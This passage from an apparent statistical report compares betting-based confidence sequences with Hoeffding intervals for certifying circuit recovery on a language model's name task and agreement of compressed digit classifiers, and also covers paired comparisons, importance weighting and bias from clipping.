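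Because of the limit of 0.5, the half-width at 2,000 prompts could not fall below 0.003, even if every score were identical. The reported half-width of 0.005 is close to this minimum.

### Results for the name-task circuits

Asiaee counts a claim as *certified* when the lower end of the interval reaches the stated threshold. He tested circuits with three to 13 heads on up to 2,000 prompts each:

| Heads in the circuit | Average recovery | Prompts to certify 0.90, betting | Prompts to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Prompts to certify 0.95, betting |
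|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | over 2,000 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | over 2,000 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 1,954 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

The Hoeffding version could not certify 0.95 for any circuit within 2,000 prompts. For the 13-head circuit, it would need about 25,000, roughly 70 times as many as betting. Circuits with similar averages can need very different numbers of prompts. The seven-head circuit needed four times as many as the 13-head circuit to certify 0.95, because its average is only 0.009 above the threshold, compared with 0.022 for the 13-head circuit.

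A researcher can certify a threshold of 0.90 and then continue to 0.95 without a correction, because the confidence sequence already covers every threshold. Testing five circuits does require one, and a Bonferroni correction would raise the capital needed from 20 to 100 and the number of prompts by roughly half.

The three-head circuit's high recovery, 0.964, is compatible with the much larger circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed, because the three heads are name movers. The experiments on backup heads showed that denoising favours name movers over the heads that detect the repetition.

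### Compressed image classifiers

Asiaee ran the same analysis on compressed versions of the digit classifier described at the start of this report. The table shows how often networks that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer agreed with the original, under mild interventions (a 10% chance of replacing each unit) and severe ones (50%). The first row is the compressed network discussed at the start of the report.

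| Compression method | Agreement, severe | Agreement, mild | Tests to certify 90% agreement (mild, betting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the units that vary least | 68.9% | 99.0% | 64 |
| Merge units with a fitted linear formula | 55.9% | 98.4% | 93 |
| Remove random units | 52.1% | 95.4% | 249 |

All three networks agree with the original at least 90% of the time under mild interventions, but none does under severe ones. The half-width for the severe tests was 4.6 percentage points, so the best network's interval has an upper end of 73.5%, and the data rule out 90% agreement. This is a stronger result than the three-head circuit's failure to be certified at 0.90 with the Hoeffding method, which happened only because 2,000 prompts were too few.

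The 64 tests are close to the minimum that the betting method allows. If every test succeeds and every bet is the maximum, each test multiplies the capital by 1.05, so the capital takes 62 tests to reach 20. An uncompressed copy of the network, which always agrees with the original, also needed 64.

### Checking the coverage

*Coverage* is the fraction of intervals that contain the true value. Asiaee reports coverage from 0.930 to 1.000 for the betting method. The 0.930 comes from intervals with a nominal level of 90%, so it exceeds that level.

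In the hardest test, he checked the interval after every ten samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a value chosen in advance. He repeated this 500 times at each level on the image classifier:

| Nominal level | Coverage, betting | Coverage, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| 95% | 0.966 | 1.000 |
| 99% | 0.992 | 1.000 |

The betting intervals' coverage rates are all above their nominal levels. The Hoeffding intervals always contained the true value, which confirms that they are wider than necessary. With 500 repetitions, the standard error of the 0.992 coverage rate is 0.004, so the simulation alone could not distinguish a true coverage of 99% from one slightly below it. The coverage guarantee comes from the mathematical proof, and the simulation is mainly a check that the software implements the method correctly.

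### Comparing two circuits on the same prompts

The 13-head circuit scored 0.008 higher than the three-head circuit. Each interval has a half-width of about 0.005, so the two overlap slightly, which might suggest that the difference is too small to establish. But overlapping intervals are a poor test when both circuits have scores on the same prompts. An invented example shows why:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
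|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.930 | 0.056 |
| Circuit B | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.910 | 0.059 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.007 |

Subtracting one score from the other on each prompt cancels the effect of that prompt's difficulty, as when Wang compared models question by question. Treating the two rows as separate samples gives a standard error of 0.036 for the difference, while using the last row gives 0.003.

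The same confidence sequences work for paired differences. A difference between two scores can range from −1 to 1, so the researcher first adds 1 and divides by 2 to bring it into the required range of 0 to 1. This rescaling halves the difference that the betting method has to detect. With Asiaee's limit on bets, establishing a difference of 0.008 would take at least 1,500 prompts, even if every prompt showed the same difference.

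Asiaee compared two of the compressed image classifiers this way under severe interventions. The network with merged units disagreed with the original network less often than the one with random units removed, by 3.3 percentage points. The confidence interval for this difference had a half-width of 6.7 points with the Hoeffding method and 1.6 with the betting method, so only the betting interval excluded zero. A reader who saw only the Hoeffding interval might conclude that merging and random removal perform equally well, when the interval was too wide to detect the difference.

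### Sampling more of the likely failures

The plain average is biased when the researcher tests more of the interventions that often fail, so the researcher has to reweight the results. The *importance weight* of a test is the probability of choosing its intervention under the original plan, divided by the probability of choosing it under the new plan.

Suppose that 90% of the planned interventions are mild and fail 1% of the time, while 10% are severe and fail 40% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 4.9%. The researcher now draws 70% of the tests from the original plan and makes the other 30% all severe:

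| | Share in the original plan | Share in the new plan | Weight | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.90 | 0.63 | 1.43 | 1% |
| Severe | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 40% |

The unweighted failure rate is now 0.63 × 0.01 + 0.37 × 0.40 = 15.4%, about three times the correct rate. Multiplying each failure by its weight before averaging gives 0.63 × 1.43 × 0.01 + 0.37 × 0.27 × 0.40 = 4.9%, as before.

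Keeping 70% of the tests on the original plan caps every weight at 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Without this cap, a few tests with very large weights could dominate the average. The researcher can update the new plan after every test, but has to choose each intervention before seeing its score.

In Asiaee's experiments, steering did not save tests. He compared ordinary random sampling with two steered versions, one using the network's weights to choose which units to replace and the other using past failures. The figures are medians over five repetitions:

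| Claim to certify | Random sampling | Steered by network weights | Steered by past failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement is below 70% (estimate about 55%) | 88 | 201 | 118 |
| Agreement is at least 90% (estimate about 92%) | 1,217 | 1,708 | 3,800 |

Asiaee concludes that steering by past failures is more useful for exposing failures than for certifying high fidelity. In the first row, steering needed fewer tests than random sampling in three of the five repetitions, but its median number of tests was higher. That row is an easy case for random sampling because almost half of all tests failed. Steering should help most when failures are rare and concentrated in a few interventions, as in the invented example, where it cuts the variance of a single weighted result by more than half.

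The weights themselves account for some of the extra tests needed. The betting method needs scores between 0 and 1, so it divides the weighted scores by 1.43, and the capital grows more slowly. If every test agrees, certifying 90% agreement takes at least 88 tests instead of 62.

### How clipping turns noise into bias

The Hoeffding and betting methods both need scores with known limits, which is why Asiaee clips recovery to between 0 and 1. Clipping removes negative values but leaves small positive ones, so variation that should average out to zero no longer does. For a component with no average effect, whose recovery varies normally between prompts with standard deviation σ, the average after clipping is

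σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

With a standard deviation of 0.1, the component appears to recover 0.04. The same thing happens in reverse near 1:

| True average recovery | −0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average after clipping | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.892 | 0.960 |

Using more prompts makes the interval more misleading. With 10,000 prompts, an ordinary interval for the component with no effect would be about 0.039 to 0.041. That is correct for the clipped average, but a reader would take it as strong evidence that the component matters.

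If a circuit fully restored the clean score on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.10 between prompts, clipping recovery at 1 would lower its average to between 0.96 and 0.97. The five circuits scored between 0.959 and 0.972, so some of their shortfall from 1, and some of the differences between them, could come from how much recovery varies between prompts rather than from its average. Averages of the unclipped scores would show whether it does.

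Asiaee defends clipping by arguing that extreme values may reflect unnatural activations instead of meaningful effects. This is a reason to clip a recovery of 30, but not one of −0.05, which may mean that the component slightly hurts the answer. A wider range, such as −1 to 2, would keep nearly all the ordinary values, but the researcher would have to rescale the scores to fit between 0 and 1, which triples the Hoeffding half-width. With betting, the floor at 2,000 prompts would rise from 0.003 to 0.009, which is still narrow enough for most purposes.

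Another option is a method that doesn't need limits. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) develops confidence sequences that rely on a large-sample approximation, as ordinary intervals do. The method in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* is also approximate and starts from the usual estimate and standard error. When the researcher tunes it for a planned sample size, the interval at that size extends about 3.0 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. For the invented head H with 1,000 prompts, this would widen the interval from ±0.045 to ±0.07 logits. The researcher could then stop early without clipping anything, but would have to choose the planned size before looking at the data.

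### Prompts, interventions and metric

The intervals apply only to the average that the researcher defined. In one of Asiaee's image experiments, changing how he measured disagreement had no detectable effect on fidelity when each unit had at most a 20% chance of replacement. At 50%, counting how often the answers differed gave a fidelity of 0.674, while a clipped Kullback–Leibler divergence gave 0.578. The intervals did not overlap, although each was valid for its own measure.

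A confidence interval also doesn't show whether the experiment contains a mistake. A fourth compression method removed units by setting them to zero, and the compressed network's outputs matched the original's about 10% of the time, roughly what guessing among ten digits would give. Agreement was this low even when the network kept 384 of its 512 units, although removing the same number at random left 98.8% agreement under mild interventions. The method may have removed exactly the wrong units, but a fault in the code or the comparison seems more likely.

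The guarantee also assumes that each prompt is a new draw from the stated population, so a claim about the task in general needs the grouping by template described earlier. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* similarly treats each respondent, who answers several questions, as one unit. A researcher could do the same with templates, but the large-sample approximation would need far more than the 15 in the name task to be reliable.
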